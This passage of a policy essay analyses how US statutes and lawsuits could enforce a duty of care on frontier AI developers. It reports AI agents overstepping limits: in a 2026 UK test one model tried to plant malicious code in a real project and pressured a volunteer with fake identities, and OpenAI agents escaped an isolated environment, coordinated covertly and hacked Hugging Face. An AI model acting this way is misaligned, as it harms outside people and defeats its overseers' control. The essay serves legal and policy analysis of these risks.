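Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil therefore says, in a discussion of his summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are connected. If precautions that halve accidents like the one in the trial would also halve the risk of catastrophe, the developer should pay the full $2 billion. If they would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 5%, a simple proportional rule would cut the award to a tenth of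 that, $200 million. The jury would then have to estimate this connection as well as the probability and size of the catastrophe.

Weil thinks a legislature is more likely than the courts to adopt the idea. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they have no precedent for calculating them from injuries that did not happen. A legislature can also announce the rule before the first accident, whereas a court has to wait for a case. SB 1047 would not have adopted the idea, because it allowed punitive damages only under California's existing rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud.

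### Proving a risk that did not materialize

When the state acts before any harm, it has no accident to investigate, so it has to use test results and expert estimates to show that a risk was unreasonable. Those estimates may differ by a factor of 20, and if nothing ever goes wrong, nobody will find out which was right.

A drafter can avoid much of the difficulty of estimating risk by penalising the missing precaution instead. A prosecutor can prove drunk driving with a blood test, without calculating how likely the driver was to crash. Similarly, a court can find that a developer skipped a test its competitors ran, or released a model that had failed the developer's own test, without knowing the probability of a biological attack. SB 1047 would have helped by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. This approach is less useful for dangers that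 nobody knows how to test for, which may be the most serious.

**Hindsight bias** is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In a 1995 experiment reported in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should take further precautions against a flood. Three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify them. Other participants saw comparable evidence but learned that the flood had happened, and a majority found the city negligent for not taking the precautions. A procedure meant to reduce the bias made no significant difference.

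This partly supports acting early, since a court that rules before any disaster cannot know that one will follow. But the bias could return in near-miss cases. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system deceived its overseers may overestimate how close it came to killing thousands of people. A statute can limit them to considering what the developer could have known at the time, though the experiment gives little reason to expect this to be enough. Judges could at least require the plaintiff's experts to base their estimates on tests from before the incident.

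A more serious problem is that penalising risk before anyone is harmed can **discourage tests and disclosure**. The state's case may then rest mostly on one alarming test result, so a developer has a reason not to run the test or not to write down the result. According to Kierans and colleagues, something similar happened in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where "strategic overlooking" let safety problems persist despite formal compliance.

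One reply is to make failure to test a violation in itself. SB 1047 did this by requiring developers to assess a model before using or releasing it. But a company that wants a reassuring result can still test half-heartedly. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that good records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. That research concerned the nuclear industry, where operators know what to do about most of the problems they record, whereas an AI developer may record a danger it has no way to remove.

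The best answer is probably leniency for developers that report their own problems. American aviation regulators waive penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An AI statute could do the same for a developer that reports a bad result and holds back the model until it has dealt with the problem. It could reserve the largest fines for developers that conceal bad results.

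### Private plaintiffs in federal court

Congress cannot solve the problem by letting anyone sue over a dangerous model. The US Constitution requires a private plaintiff in federal court to have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The 1,853 people whose reports it had sent to other businesses could recover damages. The other 6,332 could not, although Congress had given consumers a right to sue. The Court held that the risk that the company would send out their reports later was not a concrete injury. On this reasoning, someone who faces only a risk of harm from a developer's released model could not claim damages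 in federal court.

The decision left more room for injunctions, which a plaintiff may seek to prevent a future harm that is sufficiently imminent and substantial. Few people could show this for an AI-assisted pandemic, because the danger is uncertain and threatens everyone about equally.

The rule allows enforcement before harm but limits who can bring a case. The federal government can sue over a violation of federal law without being injured, and state courts set their own standing rules, some of which are looser. The rule would not have obstructed SB 1047, which relied on California's attorney general for enforcement. A federal statute that relied mainly on private lawsuits could not be used against most careless developers until someone had been hurt. Weil's proposal fits the rule better because his plaintiffs have already suffered a small injury.

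### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise for AI agents on a simulated network. Some agents acted against real people and organisations outside it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

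AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It accepted that it was too slow to reconsider the internet access as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable without going beyond the intended task. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it sometimes misbehaved even when its instructions were correct.

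Suppose the final version of SB 1047 had been in force and had covered both models.

**The release ban** would not have applied to the test if it was a "reasonable evaluation". AISI's admissions leave some doubt about whether it was, although the tester made the mistakes, not Anthropic. The ban would have mattered more for Anthropic's other customers. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the company offered the model by invitation for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers in the general-release version. The attorney general could have cited the incident as evidence that offering the model this way was too risky. It would have been weak evidence on its own, because a failed attack on one project is far less serious than mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The original RAISE ban would have raised much the same question.

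A court could have fined Anthropic only if the company itself had committed a violation. California could have argued that Anthropic had not taken reasonable care to train the model against attacking strangers. Anthropic could have replied that the model may have thought the whole exercise was fictional, because AISI could not yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. The court would also have had to consider whether Anthropic could have foreseen the behaviour before July, since AISI had not expected anything so severe.

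The state would also have had to show an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The malicious code might have qualified while it was awaiting approval, if enough people used the software. If the court agreed and the model had been trained with $1 billion of computing, the fine could have reached $100 million.

AISI would not have faced a fine under SB 1047, because the bill's duty of care applied to whoever trained the model and its definition of a "person" left out government bodies. A private testing company that made the same mistakes would also have avoided a fine, unless it had trained a covered model. A drafter who wants to cover careless testing should place a separate duty on anyone who runs a frontier model with its safeguards off.

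An injunction seems the most useful of the tools here. A court could have ordered Anthropic to let testers turn off the filters only if they restricted the model's internet access and monitored it in real time. That would be far less disruptive than withdrawing the model. But a judge might have seen no remaining threat of irreparable injury, because AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and promised to take both precautions. The state could have replied that, by AISI's own account, open internet access and disabled filters had been common in such tests elsewhere.

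**Punitive damages** would have failed because no plaintiff had a real injury. The volunteer lost some time, and GitHub, which hosts the project, had to help clean up. Negligence law rarely compensates such losses. The incident was the kind of warning that Weil wants the law to act on, but it did too little damage for his method to work. A legislature could fix this by entitling anyone attacked by an AI system to a fixed sum, perhaps $10,000, and letting the jury add punitive damages.

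The jury would have to divide the blame between Anthropic, which trained the model, and AISI, which connected it to the internet. As part of a foreign government, AISI would probably claim immunity from American courts, leaving Anthropic to pay. Anthropic might then refuse to give testers a version without filters, and the next model's tendency to deceive people might go unnoticed until after its release. A fair rule would reduce the developer's share when an independent tester caused the accident and the developer had required sensible precautions.

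Officials can use these tools only if they learn of the incident. AISI published its own account, but a company that had a similar accident during internal testing might not. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the incident had clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The current RAISE Act probably would not require one. Its definition of a reportable incident covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, but not one that deceives a stranger without hurting anyone.

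## Enforcement by a federal agency or an attorney general

Injured people can sue a developer, but they normally see its internal records only after a judge has let their case proceed. Most of the federal proposals therefore rely at least partly on a public enforcer, which may be an agency that supervises the industry or an attorney general who sues companies.

### Powers that private lawsuits lack

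Suppose a developer decides not to buy the $20 million monitoring system from the earlier examples. A statute could let an official demand the memo explaining that decision, even if the model has not yet hurt anyone. Government scientists could then test how often attempts to misuse the model succeed. If the results were bad, the official could order the company to install the system, and could write a rule requiring every comparable developer to do the same.

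A judge hearing a private suit could do very little of this. Judges rely on the evidence the two sides present and don't run their own tests. They can order a losing company to change its conduct, but its competitors must infer from the judgment what a court might expect of them. Many private suits also end in confidential settlements, which teach the rest of the industry nothing.

An official can also act for people who have no reason to sue. The risk of an AI-assisted pandemic falls on a whole population, and no individual would gain enough from reducing it to justify the cost of a lawsuit, even if the rules on standing allowed one.

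### Agency or attorney general

An attorney general can investigate and sue a company, but a judge decides whether the company broke the law and what it must do as a result. This suits a statute that states a general duty and leaves the details to the courts. It suits technical standards less well, because an attorney general's staff also handle fraud, pollution and price-fixing, and few of them could assess a test for biological-weapons capability. An agency can hire specialists, follow the same few companies for years and revise its rules as models change.

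Early versions of California's SB 1047 combined enforcement by the attorney general with a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would have collected developers' safety certifications, issued guidance and charged fees to cover its costs. The August 2024 amendments removed the division. Developers would instead have sent their statements of compliance to the attorney general, and a nine-member board inside an existing state agency would have approved the rules on thresholds and audits. This made the bill cheaper and less alarming to the industry, but it left the attorney general to enforce a duty of reasonable care without a dedicated technical staff. The attorney general would probably have had to hire outside experts for each case, and many of the best-qualified people work for the developers.

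Under New York's RAISE Act, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services registers large developers and receives their incident reports, while the attorney general brings lawsuits. A duty-of-care statute could divide enforcement the same way, with the office advising on whether a company's precautions were reasonable.

### Expertise, capture and political control

An enforcement agency is useful only if its staff understand the models. The obvious federal candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Great American AI Act, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, puts CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an annual average of more than 200 times CAISI's appropriation.

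Money would not solve the whole problem, because some of the necessary science does not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, warns that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods nobody has yet developed. An agency with a deadline for writing rules might have to copy whatever the leading companies already do.

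That would be a mild form of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The risk is high in frontier AI because the agency would deal with only a few companies, depend on them for information and recruit from the same small pool of experts. Its staff might also hope to work for those companies later, at several times their government salary. An attorney general is less exposed to capture, since AI developers are a small part of the office's work.

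Political control is the more worrying problem. The president can dismiss a commerce secretary at will, and a secretary with the power to block a model could delay the product of a company that had offended the president or overlook the failings of one that had supported him. An agency led by a commission formally has more protection, but President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025.

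The government can exert power over AI developers even when no statute defines that power. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, describes an administration framework that already works much like licensing. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A statute would at least define what the government can demand of companies and let them challenge it in court.

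### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

The April 2024 framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King left Congress to choose an enforcer from among a new agency, an existing department and a body coordinating several of them. Developers of the largest models would have had to notify the chosen body before training and obtain a licence before release. A later bill, S. 5616, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office for the role. The office would have overseen advanced chips and the companies that rent out computing power as well as the models. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

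Senators Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department to run the testing programme in their 2025 risk-evaluation bill. The choice makes sense for weapons risks, because the department runs the national laboratories that design and maintain America's nuclear weapons. Developers would have to submit their models to the programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day, but the models would not have to pass the tests. The bill would therefore produce evidence needed for a duty of care without creating one. Unless some other law stopped it, a company could cooperate fully, learn that its model gave expert help with nerve agents and still release it.

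Senator Blackburn's March draft includes a duty of care and has the FTC enforce it. National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) explains that the January 2026 version would also have had frontier developers report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security on catastrophic risk and take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme. The March draft keeps the testing but drops the reporting.

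The FTC is a reasonable choice to enforce a duty that protects a chatbot's users. It already investigates companies that mislead or harm consumers, and it can demand documents without first filing a lawsuit. A company that knowingly breaks one of its consumer-protection rules can face a penalty of a little over $50,000 per violation, so the total can quickly become large for a product with millions of users. However, the commission has no special knowledge of pathogens or of models that escape human control. If Congress extended Blackburn's duty to catastrophes, it should have another agency enforce that part or require the FTC to rely on the Energy Department's tests.

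### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would put CAISI in charge. It would raise the centre's authorized budget to $100 million and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal salary scale allows. Even then, the smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would spend more than 30 times as much as CAISI.

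The draft would leave much of the checking to independent verification organizations, private bodies that CAISI would license to assess developers' safety measures. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that private bodies can adapt faster than a federal regulator. State attorneys general would share enforcement with the U.S. attorney general, so that Washington would not be "a single point of failure". In return, the draft would make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

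Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill keeps the verification organizations but requires only "very large" developers to hire one. It also replaces CAISI as administrator with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the main rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the only basis for this position is a single line in the bill's definitions. The bill also sets no budget for the work, and its fees on developers cover only the cost of a registry.

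Suppose a very large developer skips the $20 million monitoring system, and the verification organization reports this as a serious deficiency. Under the July bill, the company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the organization has another seven to say whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company must send the Under Secretary its own account and the organization's opinion.

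If the company replies that it will do nothing, it has not clearly broken the law. The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for offences such as refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the facts in that account, but it does not list failure to fix the problem. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might narrow this gap, but the bill does not list breaking those rules as an offence.

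The result changes if the company's published safety framework promised monitoring, because the bill requires developers to follow their own frameworks. The fines could then exceed the price of the system after 20 days. This gives the company a good reason to buy the system, but also a reason not to promise monitoring. The Under Secretary could counter this by requiring every framework to include monitoring.

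The verification organizations assess whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This standard is easier to meet than reasonable care. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the developer of a more useful model could leave more avoidable risk in place. The Hand test instead weighs each further precaution against its cost. In the earlier example, the $20 million system cut the expected loss from $50 million to $10 million, so negligence law would require it. Under the Act's definition, a model with $1 billion in expected benefits would pass without that system.

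The verifiers also have a conflict of interest, because each developer chooses its own verifier and presumably pays it. The bill requires rules on conflicts and lets the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence, including when models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But it also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury. A lenient verifier would therefore have little to fear except losing its licence, and the Under Secretary would need expert staff to detect the leniency.

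Employees could help by reporting what verifiers miss, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Under the bill, members of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. That channel would not obviously cover an employee who knows that the company is ignoring its safety framework if no incident has occurred yet.

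**State attorneys general** have less power under the bill than the sponsors' language suggests. They can sue after opting in to receive developers' reports. But if the federal attorney general sues first, no state can sue the same company over the same violations while that case continues. If a state sues first, a later federal case pauses the state's case, which can resume only if the federal one ends without a binding decision on the merits. A federal attorney general who wanted to protect a company might therefore file a suit and settle it cheaply. States would be a much better safeguard against political favouritism if they could continue their own cases unless a judge found the federal one adequate.

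**Emergency orders** are the bill's strongest power. The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has two stages:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The company can request a hearing, but the secretary decides the outcome. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review the order until a final one follows.
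- A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, though the secretary can renew it. The company can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Violating either kind of order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

The word "imminent" limits the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the disaster need not be close. A company would reply that this reading makes "imminent" pointless, and a court might agree. A drafter could avoid the dispute by requiring the harm itself to be likely within a stated period.

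Unless it says otherwise, an order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, which would include many distilled copies. However, it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them, so an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

The bill also tries to limit political abuse. The secretary would have to notify Congress of each order within three days and publish the final ones. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a useful safeguard against the kind of informal licensing that Conner describes, though a president could still restrict a model by giving a different reason.

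*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pressed for a committee markup in September and for new language on keeping models contained. He was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Another bipartisan bill cited the same incident. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

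Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on November 19, would add corrective orders and an Office of AI Security. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised to release the full text later. Corrective orders could fill the largest gap in the July bill, between a fine for late paperwork and an emergency suspension. For example, the department could order a developer without a monitoring system to install one. The power's usefulness will depend on what the department must prove before using it. An office with its own staff would be better than a single appointee, provided Congress funds it.

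### The Senate talks of September 2026

The FRONTIER Act contains no general duty of care, but in September three senators were negotiating a bill that would have included one. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democratic negotiator. They were under unusual pressure because an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning that many people building AI believed it might kill everyone within a few years, and leaders of some of the largest AI companies were calling for slower development.

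*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a bill that would have required companies to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The article's details come mostly from unnamed aides and lobbyists. The bill would have applied to the most advanced models. The government could have blocked the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

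Three days later, Rozen reported that the negotiators were also discussing two powers for the commerce secretary. The secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products.

In negligence law, the injured person must usually show that the company was careless. With the power to demand proof, the secretary could make the company explain its precautions while they could still prevent harm. The secretary would also need the auditors, because reading the company's documents alone would mean relying on tests that the company had chosen and run.

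The reports leave open what would happen if the proof was inadequate. If the secretary could only block the model, the penalty might be too severe for a modest failing, and the secretary might hesitate to use it. A power to order a specific correction would be more useful in most cases. The duty should also be worded to require reasonable care as well as good intentions, because a company could honestly design a model "with the goal" of preventing catastrophe and still do it badly.

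The role of the courts was also unsettled. Roll Call reported that Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models, while Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges". If the government needs a court's approval before it can block a release, a dangerous model might spread while the judge considers the evidence. If a court reviews the block only afterwards, a company with a safe model might lose months of sales because an official was wrong or vindictive. A sensible compromise would let the secretary delay a release for perhaps two weeks and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review seems too long for a power that a president could abuse, although a shorter period would be hard on an understaffed agency.

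Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, thought the talks were not ambitious enough. She wrote that meaningful legislation would require experts at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, thought the bill would be difficult to pass but still considered it the most likely route to federal action that year. Congress also had little time to pass it, since the House planned to sit for only one week before the November election and the Senate for three.

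By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the committee would take no action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that they had no bipartisan agreement, and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks can say how the duty would have worked.

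### Cantwell's framework and the December bills

Cantwell released her own six-point framework on October 7. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that houses CAISI, would set safety standards for frontier models and update them as risks changed. Government and private testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Her staff expected to divide the testing by expertise, with national-security specialists testing for weapons risks and private testers checking whether models deceive their operators. Developers would have to report serious incidents, including unsafe cases of a model improving itself without human instruction.

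The framework does not name an enforcer or set penalties. According to Roll Call, a committee aide said those details would emerge as the framework became a bill, and that they might include civil or criminal penalties. The standards body has little experience as a regulator, because companies mostly follow its standards voluntarily. It would be better for the body to write the standards and for another office to punish violations. This would also help the body keep the companies' technical cooperation.

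Cantwell's standards could go beyond disclosure by requiring particular precautions. But a company could meet every standard and still ignore a new danger that the standards don't address, which a general duty of care would cover.

Two December bills take different approaches. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act puts the burden on the developer by requiring approval before release. This offers the most protection if the agency is competent but causes the most delay if it is not. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, relies on liability for what a model does, so an enforcer could act only after an incident. Under a duty of care, an enforcer could act if a developer had failed to take a precaution, even without an incident.

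### Duties of care, testing and disclosure

Only two of the designs in the table contain a general duty of care. The FRONTIER Act entry describes the July bill.

| Proposal | Enforcer | Main powers | Penalties | Duty of care? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King (2024) | Undecided at first; later a new AI Safety Review Office | Licensing; oversight of models, chips and rented computing | None set in the April outline | No | Bill lapsed January 2025 |
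| Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | Energy Department | Compulsory testing before release | At least $1 million a day | No | Pending |
| Blackburn draft (2026) | FTC | Investigations, rules, minimum safeguards | FTC penalties | Yes, to chatbot users | Discussion draft |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | CAISI; federal and state attorneys general | Rules, audits, licensed verifiers | Civil penalties and injunctions | No | Discussion draft |
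| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | Rules, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | No | Pending; revised outline in November |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks (2026) | Commerce Department | Demands for proof, government auditors, blocked releases | Not reported | Yes, against catastrophic risk | No published text |
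| Cantwell framework (2026) | Undecided | Federal standards, continuous testing, audits | Undecided | No | Outline |

The difference between a disclosure law and a duty of care matters most when a company is honest about a danger it has done little to prevent. Suppose a developer reports that its model can help amateurs make a nerve agent and that its safeguards stop only half of all attempts. The report may fully satisfy a disclosure law, but under a duty of care it would be evidence against the developer, and an official could ask why the developer had not used a better safeguard.

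Disclosure rules are easier to enforce than a duty of care because an official can check whether a report exists and is accurate without deciding how much care is enough. They also produce the evidence that an enforcer of a duty would need. The FRONTIER Act already has most of these provisions. Adding a clause that requires very large developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic risk, with penalties for violations, would make it a duty-of-care statute. The clause should use negligence law's test rather than the bill's looser comparison of total benefits and risks.

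### The next Congress

Democrats take over the majority in January 2027, after what WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) calls a "blue tidal wave" in the November elections. This should help proposals with stronger public enforcement, and some of the industry expects such a proposal. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has called on the new Congress to set federal AI safety standards (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026).

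President Trump would still be the main obstacle under a new majority. He has said that existing powers are adequate, and his administration prefers voluntary commitments such as the White House accord of September 2026. A duty of care would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, which would require many Republican votes. Senators in the minority can also block most bills. The negotiators will probably still have to offer Cruz and his colleagues something they want, most likely limits on state law.

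Congressional committees can investigate AI companies without new legislation by demanding documents and questioning executives in public, and WilmerHale advises the companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. A committee cannot fine a company for carelessness, but it can reveal what the company knew about a danger. WilmerHale also advises companies to check that any voluntary commitments match what they tell regulators and state attorneys general. A company that promises the public a safeguard and then doesn't use it may be liable for deception under consumer-protection law, which state attorneys general can already enforce.

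## Enforcement by lawsuits from injured people

A private right of action is a statutory right for injured people to sue. The Trump administration dislikes most new rules for AI developers but is comfortable with lawsuits. According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. He argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Some members of both parties doubt that existing law is enough and have drafted bills that would give victims a clearer claim.

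### What a right to sue adds, and what it costs

Lawsuits compensate victims, whereas fines normally go to the government. Lawsuits also give lawyers a reason to look for cases that officials have missed or would rather not bring. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, a July 2025 release from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, describes a bill on copyright and personal data. In it, Senator Blumenthal argued for giving people their own legal tools instead of relying on government enforcement alone. His argument is stronger if enforcement would otherwise be left to a commerce secretary who might protect a friendly company.

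Injured people can also obtain a developer's internal documents through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath. If a developer had decided against the $20 million monitoring system, its victims could read the memo recording that decision and question whoever wrote it. Lawsuits against tobacco companies made millions of internal documents public this way. But a judge can keep trade secrets confidential, and many cases settle before the documents become public.

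The main practical obstacle is cost. Each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, so a business that lost $300,000 to a malfunctioning AI system would not spend $1 million on experts to recover it. A statute can help by making a losing defendant pay the winner's fees. It can do less about delay. A case may take several years, and the developer will probably replace the model several times in that period. Two juries could also hear the same evidence about the same safeguard and reach opposite verdicts.

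Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose a developer carelessly omits a safeguard that would have stopped 40% of break-ins by its AI systems, and ten firms then lose $5 million each. The omission cost them about $20 million. But each firm must prove that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented its own loss, and a 40% chance is not enough, so the developer pays nothing. If the safeguard would have stopped 60% of break-ins, all ten firms could win, and the developer would pay $50 million for an omission that caused about $30 million of harm. Some courts avoid these all-or-nothing results in medical cases by awarding damages in proportion to the patient's lost chance of recovery, and Congress could adopt that rule for AI.

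Some legislators expect companies to resist private lawsuits. Roll Call (2025) reported that one senator urged technology companies to support a bill on chatbots and minors, pointing out that it did not let individuals sue. Hawley and Blumenthal nevertheless agreed that other enforcement mechanisms were needed.

### The 2023 framework

Blumenthal and Hawley's September 2023 framework proposed an independent body to license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. The body could have taken enforcement action against AI companies, and private plaintiffs could have sued them, when their systems breached someone's privacy, violated their civil rights or caused another legally recognized harm.

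The framework specified who should be able to sue, but almost none of what they would have to prove. It did not specify whether a company had to be careless to be liable, or how careless. It also left out remedies and time limits.

### The AI LEAD Act

Two years later, Senators Durbin and Hawley filled in most of those details in the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which they introduced on September 29, 2025 (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). Durbin said that letting victims sue would force companies to design for safety (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The bill draws partly on a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against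 AI Developers*).

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has no compute threshold. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover a bank's credit-scoring formula as well as a frontier model. A developer would be liable on any of four grounds:

- **Design.** The developer failed to take reasonable care over the design, and this caused the harm. The claimant must normally also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. A "manifestly unreasonable" design needs no alternative.
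- **Warnings.** The developer failed to take reasonable care in warning about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen. It need not warn about obvious risks, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18.
- **Express warranty.** The product did not match a factual statement or promise about it. If a company promised that its software never acts without permission, one harmful exception would be enough.
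- **Strict liability.** The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed, even if the developer took "all possible care".

The design and warning claims impose duties of care in the ordinary sense, although nobody can bring the claims before an injury occurs. Attorneys general can also sue under the bill, but every violation of its liability section requires harm.

The bill does not define a "defective condition", so the strict-liability claim could make the design claim redundant. If a dangerous design counts as a defective condition, no claimant would bother to prove that the developer was careless. A court would probably avoid this by limiting strict liability to products that differ from what the developer intended, like a car that left the factory with a loose bolt. But copies of a model are normally identical, so such defects would be rare. The sponsors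 should decide whether they want strict liability to apply to most of the dangerous models or to hardly any.

Deployers, the people and businesses that use an AI system or provide it to others, are liable as developers if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. Otherwise, the court must dismiss them from the case if the developer is also a defendant and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer may be liable in its place. This would help people injured by a bankrupt developer's chatbot, but it could also leave a small clinic paying for a design flaw it could not have detected, and the clinic's only recourse would be a claim against the bankrupt developer.

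A claimant could seek damages, an injunction and legal fees, and developers could not remove those rights by contract. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For minors, the four years would not start until they turn 18.

The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, if the suit was filed afterwards. Barnes & Thornburg raises concerns about fairness and due process. Applying the bill to past harm would compensate victims but could not make anyone safer, since developers cannot change how much care they took. The firm also expects disputes about defects "at the time of sale" in systems that keep learning.

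### The Hawley and Murphy bill on AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks such as browsing websites or running code on its own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

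The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), already lets many victims sue a hacker. But they must prove intent, which is hard when a company's AI agent did something that nobody at the company wanted. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that this standard was written for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He thought state tort law and the FTC's powers could fill some of the gap, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

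The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would amend the CFAA. The fullest press account is 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face civil and criminal liability, and the federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

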